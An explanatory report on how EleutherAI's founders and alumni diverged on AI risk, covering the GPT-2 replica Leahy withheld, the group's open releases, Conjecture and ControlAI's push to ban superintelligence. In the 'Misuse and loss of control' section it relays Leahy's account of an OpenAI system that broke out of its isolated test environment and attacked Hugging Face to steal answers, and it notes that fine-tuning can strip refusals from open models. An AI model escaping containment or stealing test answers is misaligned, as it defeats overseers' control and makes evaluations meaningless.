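# Divergent views on AI risk among EleutherAI's founders and alumni

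## The people, the organisations and the terms

EleutherAI is a non-profit research institute that trains AI language models and publishes them for anyone to use. It began in July 2020 as an online chat server for volunteers. Its three founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao, believed from the beginning that AI could one day be catastrophic for humanity, but they still built and released models. In 2022 Leahy and Black helped to start Conjecture, a London company that worked on AI safety and kept much of its research private. Leahy now works for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments everywhere to prohibit AI that far exceeds human abilities, while EleutherAI's present leaders argue for open models.

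### Three organisations

EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on Discord, a group-chat platform, who wanted a version of the language model GPT-3 that anyone could download. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that later made ChatGPT, had described GPT-3 a few weeks earlier but kept it on its own servers. EleutherAI credits Leahy, Black and Gao as founders and dates its main releases to between the end of 2020 and early 2022. The largest model from that period, GPT-NeoX-20B, was for a time the biggest open-source language model in the world.

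EleutherAI incorporated as a non-profit in early 2023. Stella Biderman, who had worked on its datasets and models since 2020, became executive director and head of research. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that Curtis Huebner would lead alignment (the effort to make AI do what people intend) and Shiv Purohit would lead engineering. Neither man appears on EleutherAI's *Staff* page as of December 2026. Biderman still runs the institute, Nora Belrose heads research into the inner workings of models, and Aviya Skowron heads policy and ethics.

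The institute has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Most of the work still happens on the Discord server, and EleutherAI acknowledges that the line there between employees, volunteers and visiting researchers is blurry. "EleutherAI alumnus" can therefore mean a founder or someone who helped with one project for a few months, so the views of alumni are weak evidence of what the organisation as a whole believed.

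Conjecture was a start-up backed by venture capital. Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022 around a small team that had been working since late 2021, and announced it that April. Its stated aim was to do alignment research on a larger scale. Conjecture described its founders and early staff as mostly EleutherAI alumni. Its investors included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Leahy was chief executive until 2026, when he announced that the project was ending.

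ControlAI was founded in 2023, according to Built In's *ControlAI* profile. Its leader, Andrea Miotti, was previously head of strategy and governance at Conjecture. ControlAI does no AI research. It briefs lawmakers, drafts bills and runs publicity campaigns, and in the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that is free to lobby. Its central demand is a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It rejects some other restrictions on AI, such as a moratorium on data centres, arguing that they do not address the risk of extinction.

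Accounts differ on whether Leahy co-founded ControlAI or only advised it. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* entry lists him as "Co-Founder & Advisor" from November 2023, but it rests on a single source, which a language model checked automatically. ControlAI's *About Us* page lists Miotti as "Founder & CEO" and names no co-founder. The page omits Leahy altogether, although he is now the group's US Director, so its team list is probably older than his appointment. An early team list might easily leave out an adviser, but it would be odd for it to leave out a co-founder. It is therefore more likely that Miotti founded ControlAI, and that Leahy advised it while he ran Conjecture and joined the staff in 2026. The two groups were close in either case, since Miotti came from Conjecture.

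### Who went where

The source for Leahy's 2026 position in the table is ControlAI, and the source for Biderman's, Belrose's and Skowron's is EleutherAI's staff list. Miotti's title comes from ControlAI's team list, and the lobby register of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, also lists him as the group's lobbyist. "Unconfirmed" means that no source from 2026 establishes the person's current job.

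| Person | Role at EleutherAI | Where they went | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder and early co-lead | Conjecture, as co-founder and chief executive | US Director, ControlAI |
| Sid Black | Co-founder | Conjecture, as co-founder | Unconfirmed |
| Leo Gao | Co-founder | OpenAI, on its interpretability team | Unconfirmed |
| Stella Biderman | Early researcher, executive director since 2023 | Stayed | Executive Director, EleutherAI |
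| Nora Belrose | Head of interpretability | Stayed | Head of Interpretability, EleutherAI |
| Aviya Skowron | Head of policy and ethics | Stayed | Head of Policy and Ethics, EleutherAI |
| Gabriel Alfour | None known | Conjecture, as co-founder | Unconfirmed |
| Andrea Miotti | None known | Conjecture, then ControlAI | Founder and CEO, ControlAI |

Gao left an open project to replicate OpenAI's model and went to do safety research at OpenAI, so the founders did not simply divide into builders and campaigners.

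### Models, weights and the frontier

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Training runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Mathematically, this lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. To produce text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats.

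GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion. Parameters are numbers set during training rather than by hand, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading them. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs.

A model's weights are its trained parameters. A company that keeps them on its own machines and lets customers send in questions can watch for abuse, block a user or withdraw the model. A developer who releases open weights lets anyone download, run and modify the model, and cannot recall the copies. Users usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means giving it a short round of extra training on new examples, and they can use this to make it stop refusing dangerous requests. Open weights also let outside scientists examine the model's internals and experiment on them, which customers of a closed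 model cannot do.

For Pythia, a set of models from 2023, EleutherAI published the weights, intermediate snapshots from training and the exact order of the training data. Biderman pointed out that year that outsiders could therefore reproduce the training exactly. Her remark appears in *Lessons from Stella Biderman*, a collection of her comments on podcasts.

People who debate the harm from open models often speak of marginal risk, the additional risk a model creates beyond what existing tools, such as web search or closed models, already allow. This risk depends heavily on how capable the model is. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time, so the term refers to different systems each year. GPT-3 was at the frontier in 2020, but GPT-NeoX-20B, which had roughly a ninth as many parameters, was not when it came out two years later. Race dynamics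 usually means the pressure on frontier companies to move faster and take fewer precautions because others are competing with them. A recurring complaint against open releases is that they add to this pressure.

### Alignment, infohazards and superintelligence

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, describes the goal for the most advanced case as an AI that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". Getting an AI to do what we mean is difficult because training rewards whatever earns a good score, and a system can earn one without doing what the developer had in mind. Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

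Publishing alignment research can be hazardous. An information hazard, or infohazard, is true information whose spread could cause harm, such as a recipe for a deadly virus. In AI, the worry is usually that a finding will make models more capable. Someone who works out how a model reasons, hoping to make it safer, may also have worked out how to make it reason better. This gives researchers who fear fast progress a reason to withhold their findings, while those who think safety depends on scrutiny by many independent researchers have a reason to publish. EleutherAI and Conjecture made different choices about whether to publish.

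Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, and definitions vary. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the case that AI threatens extinction, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page defines it as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The difference matters for writing laws because a regulator can test a system's capabilities, at least roughly, before its release. Whether the system is more powerful than a nation also depends on how many copies run, what they have access to and who resists them, and by the time that was clear, it would be too late for a prohibition.

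### Misuse and loss of control

"Catastrophic risk" here covers mass death, human extinction and a permanent loss of human control. People who agree that the risk is real can be thinking of quite different events, and much of the later dispute depends on which ones they mean.

Misuse means people using an AI to do great harm, such as a terrorist getting help with a pathogen or a criminal gang getting help breaking into a hospital's network. The AI may be working as designed, so alignment in the narrow sense of obedience is no protection, and an obedient model is more useful to the terrorist. The risk depends on who has access and what defenders have at their disposal. Open weights look bad for controlling access, since the developer cannot cut anyone off, but they may help defenders. Biderman argued in August 2026, in a remark included in *Lessons from Stella Biderman*, that in cybersecurity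 there is no reason to expect wide access to favour attackers over defenders in the long run. This argument does not obviously apply to biology, where a defender cannot patch a human body the way an engineer patches software.

In loss of control, the AI itself acts against human control, and its owner's good intentions do not help much. Most of Leahy's warnings are of this kind. Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*, quotes him as saying that "superintelligence is not a weapon or tool - it's an adversary", and that it would destroy any nation that built one. As an example that involves no malicious user, Leahy described an OpenAI system that struggled with a test, broke out of the isolated environment OpenAI was running it in, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers.

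These two worries lead to different remedies. Someone who worries chiefly about misuse will ask how to screen users, remove dangerous knowledge from models or strengthen defences. Someone who expects loss of control will want nobody to build a superintelligence, and will care less about who holds the weights, because it would be as deadly in a careful company's data centre as on a public website. The worries overlap, since a reckless person might deliberately set an uncontrolled system loose, and open weights would make that easier. Biderman also has a remedy that bears on loss of control. She thinks the path to a safer world is to make AIs less "agentic", that is, less able to pursue goals through their own chains of actions.

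### The puzzle

The people in this report shared a project and a worry about AI, but came to support opposing policies. Biderman stayed with open models without losing that worry. In the same August 2026 interview, she said that if the goal is to make the world as safe as possible, people should not be developing frontier models, "just full stop", a statement Leahy could have made. She also thinks AI is advancing quickly, and said its progress had surprised her even though she had long been more bullish than most. Yet EleutherAI, which she leads, publishes models and says it firmly rejects leaving decisions about the technology to "the employees of a handful of companies", while Leahy asks governments to ban the most advanced form of AI for everyone.

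The two policies are compatible in principle. Built In notes that ControlAI supports the continued development of narrower AI, and a ban on superintelligence would not affect a model the size of GPT-NeoX-20B. The policies conflict over models that are more capable than that but short of superintelligence. If publishing these models brings dangerous systems closer, or puts so many capable copies in circulation that no government could enforce a ban, it undermines the prohibition Leahy wants. But if independent researchers need them to learn how to control AI, withholding them leaves the public dependent on the few companies whose judgement both Leahy and Biderman distrust.

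## The GPT-2 replica Leahy first withheld, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, but withheld the largest version because it thought releasing it was too risky. Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained his own copy and announced in June, a year before EleutherAI existed, that he would publish it. A week later he decided not to. He released it in November, after OpenAI had released the original.

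### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening, it could sometimes write several paragraphs that looked human-written. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It also made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

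OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that people might use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others online. It also wanted AI researchers to work out norms for what to publish, as biologists and computer security researchers had done for years. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences.

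Researchers disagreed sharply about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Some supported OpenAI for raising the subject, but according to *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), many prominent researchers were openly critical, and one suggested that the decision was either futile or a way of creating hype.

### Building the copy

Leahy has since said that GPT-2 struck him as the breakthrough, and that he copied it to understand it and work on making such systems safer. He had to collect the training text himself from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and spent around €500 on cloud computing to download and process it. Google supplied time on large clusters of TPUs, its machine-learning chips, which was far more expensive. The biggest model took about a week to train.

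Few students could have paid for that themselves. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, put the cost of training the original GPT-2 at about $43,000 in a post quoted in Willison's *13 posts tagged "gpt-2"*. By January 2026, Karpathy could train a higher-scoring model for about $73. Withholding a model's weights therefore delays others for only a limited time, which depends on how quickly training gets cheaper.

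### The case for publishing it

Leahy announced his copy in two posts on 6 June 2019. One covered the technical work, and the other was a long essay, "GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker", which opened with a disclaimer that he was "absolutely 100% open to the idea that I am wrong".

One argument for publishing the copy was that if a student could make one, a hostile government could too, so secrecy would mostly stop honest people from studying the model. Leahy made this argument about GPT-3 in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a podcast interview he gave after founding Conjecture. In his view, 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came from OpenAI publishing its paper, because if "a few hackers in a cave" could build such models, the Russian government certainly could.

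Others who built models like GPT-2 reasoned similarly. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own copy in August 2019 to show that a malicious person could easily make one and that OpenAI's partial release was futile. Gokaslan, interviewed for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), compared GPT-2 to a software flaw. Security researchers who find a flaw often wait only about a month before making it public, and he thought OpenAI's delay of several months was too long.

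Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison holds. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because programmers can write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone automatically. Other harms have no easy fix, and large amounts of convincing fake text may be one of them. They also pointed out that publication most helps people who can use a finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. This is a problem for the argument from replication, because a small-time spammer, unlike a government, could not have trained GPT-2 but would benefit from a free download.

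### The argument that changed his mind

On 13 June Leahy published another essay, "The Hacker Learns to Trust", announcing that he would not release the model. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a hostile assessment of Conjecture that two anonymous authors published in 2023, he changed his mind partly because of conversations with OpenAI and with Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies alignment. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues gave a similar account in OpenAI's 2019 report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, writing that Leahy had intended to publish the model but changed his mind after discussion with researchers.

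The most important argument seems to have been about later models. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) reported in *Pretrained AI Models* that Leahy shared OpenAI's concerns about malicious use but was especially concerned with setting social norms for releasing AI that people could use for good or harm.

Someone could think GPT-2 perfectly safe and still see a good reason not to publish a copy, because withholding even a harmless model could help to build a norm. Whether GPT-2 was dangerous is a separate question, which depends on what it could do and who would have misused it. Suppose that a company one day builds a model that really is dangerous and decides not to release it. This protects people only if everyone else who can copy the model also holds back. If outsiders routinely publish copies within a few months, the company gives up whatever it would have gained from a release, the model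 gets out anyway, and the next company has little reason to withhold its own. It is much better to establish the habit of holding back on a harmless model, when mistakes have minor consequences, than to try to establish it once the danger has arrived.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers considering a risky publication should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In their view, researchers should not excuse publishing by saying that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. By that test, Leahy had no reason to publish his copy just because Brown students were about to publish theirs.

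But the norm argument has weaknesses. It requires outsiders to defer to a company's judgement about its own product, and the company may have commercial reasons for secrecy. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that sharing models privately could harm researchers with little computing power, and that conflicts of interest could arise. If developers withhold models that turn out to be harmless, people may also take the next warning less seriously.

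Varshney and colleagues made the more basic objection that scientists in a fast-moving field cannot be relied on to restrain themselves. They thought it was especially hard for AI researchers to step back from their work because they competed on public leaderboards for the best score on the same tests. OpenAI had limited what it distributed but had not stopped the research. They added that learning something is possible often spurs others on more than a detailed description of how to do it. All three authors worked at Salesforce, which released its own large language model that year, so they had an interest in the question. But Leahy made the same point in a later remark about the GPT-3 paper.

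Evidence from 2019 only modestly supports the norm argument. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released Grover, a model that generates fake news, in stages, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, kept some of its language models private. But the Grover team published the weights of its largest model after several months, and Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy of GPT-2 about two months after Leahy had withheld his. Developers had become more willing to delay publication, but there was no sign of a general agreement to withhold models.

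### How good the copy was

The model that Leahy agonised over was much weaker than he first believed. The usual measure of a language model's skill at prediction is perplexity, which is based on the average of −log *p* that training tries to lower. For a text of *N* words, where the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually came at position *i*,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ ).

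A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower scores are better. The table gives results on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. The last column is one divided by the perplexity, which is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct word.

| Model | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct word |
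|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 18.34 | 5.5% |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 29.41 | 3.4% |
| Best published result before GPT-2 | 39.14 | 2.6% |
| Leahy's copy, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.79 | 2.3% |

Leahy reported the score for his copy himself. Perplexity depends on how a tester splits up the text, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Leahy's model had as many parameters as the full GPT-2 but did worse than the smallest version, which had less than a tenth as many.

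Leahy publicly admitted that his original claims were wrong. His code for measuring performance was flawed, and he had used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. He had also let training and test data mix, which tends to inflate a model's scores because it has already seen some of the answers. The samples he had shown came from a version about halfway through training. He explained that he "got cold feet" on realising what he might have, and had "acted rashly". In the instructions for his code, which survive in a copy called *GPT2*, he wrote that he could not match the original's performance and did not know why. Even the anonymous critics thought the project a substantial achievement for an undergraduate who had built the whole training process from scratch.

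Withholding the copy therefore protected almost nobody. OpenAI's smallest model had been free to download since February and a larger one since May, and on this measure either would have been more useful to a propagandist than Leahy's copy. This doesn't undermine the norm argument, which never depended on the copy being dangerous. But it does mean Leahy gave up less than it seemed, so his restraint was a weaker test of whether people would hold back something valuable.

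### What he published

Leahy did publish his training code and two smaller models. One was the size of OpenAI's smallest, and the other, which he named "PrettyBig", was slightly bigger than the version OpenAI had released in May. He probably released them before July 2019, the date the anonymous critics give. In one version of his instructions, he already offered the two smaller models while still promising the largest, so that version presumably dates from before 13 June.

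The critics called the release of the code hasty because it would let anyone with enough computing power, even with little engineering skill, train a model that might be better than Leahy's. They have a point, since OpenAI had withheld its weights, training code and dataset, while Leahy withheld only the weights of his largest model. He published code for training another and explained how to gather the data. If the aim was to establish a norm of respecting a developer's decision to withhold, he followed it only in part.

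OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. It had monitored websites and anonymous forums where people with a history of spreading disinformation gathered, and had found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding. In their report, Solaiman and colleagues added that this did not rule out misuse by governments and other skilled groups, which are much harder to observe. They conceded that keeping the model secret was no longer workable because motivated people could replicate it. They thanked Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen for comments on drafts.

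The lack of visible misuse suggests that GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, though the delay might have prevented some misuse. Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, reflected on the episode in an essay quoted by Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*. He compared forecasting AI risks to investing in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

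Leahy published his own 1.5-billion-parameter model on 13 November, about a week after OpenAI released the original. This fits his reasoning in June quite well, because OpenAI was no longer withholding its model and he could not undermine a decision it had already reversed. His critics nevertheless later cited the episode as one of several changes of position on releasing models.

Leahy later told the Open Source Initiative that he had "two conflicting parts" on questions like this. He noticed that people had feared most new technologies, including electricity, and had generally been glad of them afterwards, but he also saw specific risks that were not hypothetical. He was already torn in June 2019, when he promised to publish his GPT-2 replica and then withdrew the promise within a week. He had not resolved the conflict by July 2020, when OpenAI was again keeping a model, GPT-3, on its own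 servers. The argument that had persuaded him to withhold the replica applied just as well to GPT-3, yet he helped start a group to copy GPT-3 and give the copy away.

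## Open-source building and alignment talk on the EleutherAI Discord, 2020–2021

EleutherAI grew out of a joke on Shawn Presser's Discord server for people interested in machine learning. In the summer of 2020, Leahy saw a paper about training very large models and suggested on the server that it would be fun to build one. Another member replied, "this but unironically". Leahy still had access to Google's TPUs from his GPT-2 project, so a few of them decided to try. They did not expect to get far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

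They soon set up their own server, called it LibreAI, and then renamed it after *eleutheria*, the Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI told this story in July 2021, in a light-hearted history of its first year, and added that safety research had always been a primary motivation. Leahy gave the Open Source Initiative a slightly different account in 2022, calling the project a hobby for "bored hackers", who began to think seriously about whether it was a good idea only once it had attracted interest and computing power. Leahy had worried about AI risk since at least 2019, but the group seems to have started building for fun and worked out the safety case along the way.

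### How the volunteers worked

Anyone could join the server, and nobody was formally a member. Phang, Bradley and colleagues wrote in *EleutherAI* (2022) that most early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Someone with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited helpers on the server and asked for a share of the group's computing power. Almost all of this happened in text channels that anyone could read and search, so a stranger could follow a project for weeks, point out a bug and then join the work. Phang and colleagues saw people with very little background in computer science become core contributors within weeks.

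Working in public had drawbacks. Better-funded laboratories could take an idea from the server and publish it first. Volunteers lost interest or delivered late, and few of them wanted to do the dull work, of which there was plenty. Laurence Golding, a web developer who had come from Reddit out of boredom, spent his first month scraping and processing data.

The group also depended on companies for computing power. Google's TPUs were enough for small models but not for one the size of GPT-3. Leahy said in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, an interview from June 2021, that the cloud company CoreWeave had approached them in December 2020. CoreWeave wanted to get into large-scale training and offered its GPUs, the chips most developers use to train models. No money changed hands. In return, the volunteers would test the hardware, thank CoreWeave "very loudly", try to make the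 model cheaper to run and publish its weights. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed them for much of 2021.

### What they released

The group published the Pile, a collection of English text for training language models, at the start of 2021 and released three rounds of models over the next 14 months.

| Release | Date | Size | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 1 January 2021 | 825 GiB of text from 22 sources | – |
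| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | Google TPUs |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Google TPUs |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | 96 CoreWeave GPUs |

When it came out, each model was the largest of its kind that anyone could download, except for an 11-billion-parameter model from another developer that performed worse than much smaller ones. None came close to the original goal of a full-size GPT-3. GPT-J did about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which OpenAI already offered through its paid service. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) ranks its own model as the 13th largest of its type in the world. The founders' argument for releasing models relied heavily on EleutherAI being that far behind.

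The volunteers regarded the two GPT-Neo models, the first of these releases, as practice for something bigger. They left them on their hard drives for months because they didn't think anyone would care much about such small models. By July people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times. Leahy has since insisted that the group thought very carefully before releasing weights. That may well be true of the larger models, but it is hard to reconcile with the group's own description of GPT-Neo.

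### Hackers who expected catastrophe

Much of the group's motivation came from irritation with closed laboratories. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training data and was, in EleutherAI's word, "stingy" with details about it, so the volunteers assembled their own dataset. They circulated a meme in which a child asks for OpenAI and gets EleutherAI, the version "at home". Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, described himself as one of the "salty people" still waiting for access to GPT-3. Leahy told The Jim Rutt Show that he wanted to study security problems that did not show up clearly in smaller models, and that OpenAI's closed model left him and other researchers stuck. Biderman later gave the US Senate a similar account of the founding, saying the first members felt that keeping GPT-3 closed stifled innovation and held back research on its limitations and biases.

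The volunteers were also fairly relaxed about permission. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) reported that their dataset contained about 100 GiB of books from a private file-sharing site, and that the books' writers had not consented. They thought it better to document questionable material than to remove it, and argued that American copyright law allowed their use of the data. An anonymous figure known as The Archivist hosted the files. Leahy thought The Archivist might be an international fugitive, and told this as a fun story.

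Biderman called herself a hacker "in the original sense of the word" in the first-year history, meaning someone who enjoys finding clever ways round a system's limits, and praised the members' "bemusing arrogance". Leahy wrote that the group had given him hope because it showed how much a few ambitious friends could do.

The same people talked constantly about AI ending the world. One member jokingly compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, except with far less money, "random nobodies from the internet" doing the work, five Soviet Unions, and "atmospheric ignition" as "the default rather than the unlikely outcome". The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, and had concluded that it almost certainly would not. A visitor called the server "an unexpectedly terrifying place", where people cheerfully discussed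 a good test result and then, just as cheerfully, "how the Earth is going to be taken apart by AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can).

EleutherAI put these jokes in its official history, next to a serious statement that alignment was one of the most important problems of its members' lifetimes, if not the most important. That makes them somewhat better evidence of what members believed than jokes usually are. If the Manhattan Project joke was about EleutherAI, it is also revealing, because it compares the members to the people who built the atomic bomb.

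### Who came for alignment

The founders brought alignment to the server and gave it its own channel, and reading groups and a series of blog posts followed. Phang and colleagues thought this interest in alignment set EleutherAI apart from BigScience and LAION, two other open research groups, which in their view paid little or no attention to the risk of human extinction. Leahy said in 2022 that combining alignment discussion with model building was deliberate. Many machine-learning researchers saw alignment as a strange preoccupation of some people in Berkeley, and he wanted them to encounter it among people who worried about it and could also train a large model.

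This worked on some of them. Purohit arrived wanting to know how a chat server could possibly copy GPT-3, and started thinking about AI safety "for the first time in my life" because the group cared about it so much. Leahy claimed larger effects. He said that several professors came for the discussion of large models and became convinced that alignment mattered, and that four of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI went into alignment. He named none of the professors and was defending his own record, so Purohit's first-hand account is probably better evidence.

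Ten members wrote a few lines for the first-year history about what the group meant to them. Only Purohit and Gao mentioned alignment or safety, and Gao did so in passing, as one of the things people liked to discuss. The others mostly wrote about how much they had learned and how exciting it was to do serious research without the usual credentials. This was a cheerful anniversary post, so the omission does not prove that they were indifferent to alignment. Most people seem to have joined because of the models, and some then picked up the worry about alignment from those around them.

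### The case for releasing a large model

The fullest early statement of the founders' reasoning is EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a short blog post from early June 2021. InfoQ (2021), a software news site, named Leahy as the post's author and presented it as his answer to people worried about misuse. He had made part of the case to VentureBeat around January, arguing that convincing machine-written text would get cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything, and that the group could have the most influence by giving academics access.

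The June post put safety research first. Leahy thought it quite possible that the first transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) would be little more than a scaled-up GPT-3. If so, researchers could learn about it in advance by studying existing models. Some abilities only appear in large models, and interpretability researchers need the weights. Because GPT-3 had been around for a year without taking over the world, Leahy was confident that models of its size were not "world-endingly dangerous". He saw a chance to do the research before more powerful models arrived.

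He also thought secrecy had failed once OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. OpenAI expected a lead of at most about six months, and Leahy listed six other large models that well-funded organisations had already trained. He expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage, and assumed they could get the technology anyway. He called language models "Photoshop for text". Nobody had dealt with faked photographs by banning Photoshop, so he thought society would have to study machine-written propaganda and develop defences against it.

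This argument depends on the claim that the people who would do the most harm can afford to train their own model, while many of the researchers who would do the most good cannot. Leahy wrote that if "random volunteers on the internet" could build such a model, just about anyone could. But these volunteers had free hardware from Google and CoreWeave, and they still needed 19 months to produce a model much smaller than GPT-3. A small-time spammer could not have done this, just as one could not have trained GPT-2. Leahy would presumably answer that such people do little of the total damage. That may have been true of the models of 2021, but it becomes less safe to assume as models get more capable.

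His prediction that others would build and release such models held up well. By the end of 2022, according to a second history by EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied with two other models as the sixth-largest public model, and the largest was as big as GPT-3. EleutherAI members had contributed to one of the bigger models, BLOOM, so this evidence is not entirely independent.

The evidence on whether the releases helped safety research is mixed. David Bau's laboratory used GPT-J in work on editing what a model "remembers", and got a model to behave as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Black and colleagues listed seven papers on the limits and ethics of language models as work that public releases had made possible, though one dated from 2020, before EleutherAI had released a model. They also saved snapshots of GPT-NeoX-20B throughout its training so that others could study how it learned. The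 group offered these to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests by the time of the second history.

Black and colleagues also pointed out that the people who opposed releasing large models were not proposing to stop using the models themselves. They thought companies and governments were "overwhelmingly more likely" than a random individual to do large-scale harm. This is a reasonable argument about misuse, but it does not help much with loss of control of AI systems.

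### What Gao thought scaling might bring

On 2 June 2021, Gao published a longer and gloomier post, *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021). It starts from the idea that a perfect predictor of text would have to understand whatever produced the text, including people and much of the world they write about. Such a model could be transformative even though its developers had trained it only to predict the next word.

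The question was whether real models were heading there. OpenAI's researchers had found scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources that go into training it. If *L* is the average of −log *p* that training tries to lower, and *C* is the amount of computation, the law has roughly the form

*L* ≈ *a* · *C*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Every tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts *L* by about the same percentage. This cannot go on forever, because the formula heads towards zero and nobody can predict human writing perfectly.

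Gao thought progress might slow down while models were still learning superficial patterns, such as the names of every town on Earth, in which case language models would never become very dangerous. But he saw a fairly good chance that the law would hold until models had learned nearly everything there was to learn from text. This frightened him because good grammar lowers *L* much more than good logic does, so models learn grammar first. Their reasoning might improve only slowly through many increases in size, and then quickly once they had run out of easier things to learn. The graph of *L* would show little sign of this in advance. In that case, he wrote, "even if we do plan we might still be screwed".

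He considered several responses, such as getting a model to imitate careful human researchers or restricting it to scientific questions. He was most interested in finding a model's internal representation of human values and using it to train another system. He gave this about a 10% chance of working, and even if it worked, he hoped only for a system good enough to help people solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

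Gao's post strengthens the case for studying large models soon, since it gives a concrete reason to think they could become dangerous. But it also weakens Leahy's reassurance. If reasoning can improve suddenly, the lack of great harm from GPT-3 is only weak evidence that a much larger model would be safe. Gao also considered whether his post was an infohazard and decided it was too late to worry, because the GPT-3 paper had already started the race. Leahy used the same reasoning to justify releasing models.

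### The limit on release

The founders never argued for releasing everything. Leahy wrote in the June post that the group would keep a quadrillion-parameter model private if it had one, because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so this limit excluded nothing that anyone could build at the time. The limit may also have been too high to be safe, since Gao thought dangerous abilities might arrive after only a few tenfold increases in size, and a 5,700-fold increase amounts to nearly four of those.

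In 2022, after starting Conjecture, Leahy described a much stricter limit, under which EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art or was larger than any before it. He complained that outsiders tended to miss this, and told the Open Source Initiative that he strongly disagreed with loosely connected groups that thought everything should be public. Black and colleagues had expressed similar caution, so he was not simply rewriting history to suit his new company. They had written that their case for publishing GPT-NeoX-20B "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", and had urged anyone with a powerful model to think carefully about what to release and when. Leahy also conceded that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, although he did not think it was.

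The limit makes most sense as a way to avoid speeding up the leading companies, which learn little from a model worse than their own. It offers less protection against misuse. A criminal without access to private models cares about what he can download, and nearly every model EleutherAI released was unprecedented among downloadable models. The limit also rises as the leading companies' models improve, so if a company trained a dangerous model, EleutherAI could in principle publish a slightly weaker version without breaking the rule.

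It was unclear who would enforce the limit. The group had no formal membership, and because findings were hard to keep private on an open server, it relied on shared norms to stop people from spreading harmful information.

### What the founders assumed

Leahy and Gao both warned that they could not speak for every member, but those who wrote for the group agreed on a good deal. They expected larger models to keep getting more capable, did not trust a few companies to study the dangers alone, and thought nobody could learn to align AI without building it. Gao and colleagues wrote in the Pile paper that the problem could be solved only through development, testing and "(hopefully non-existential) failure".

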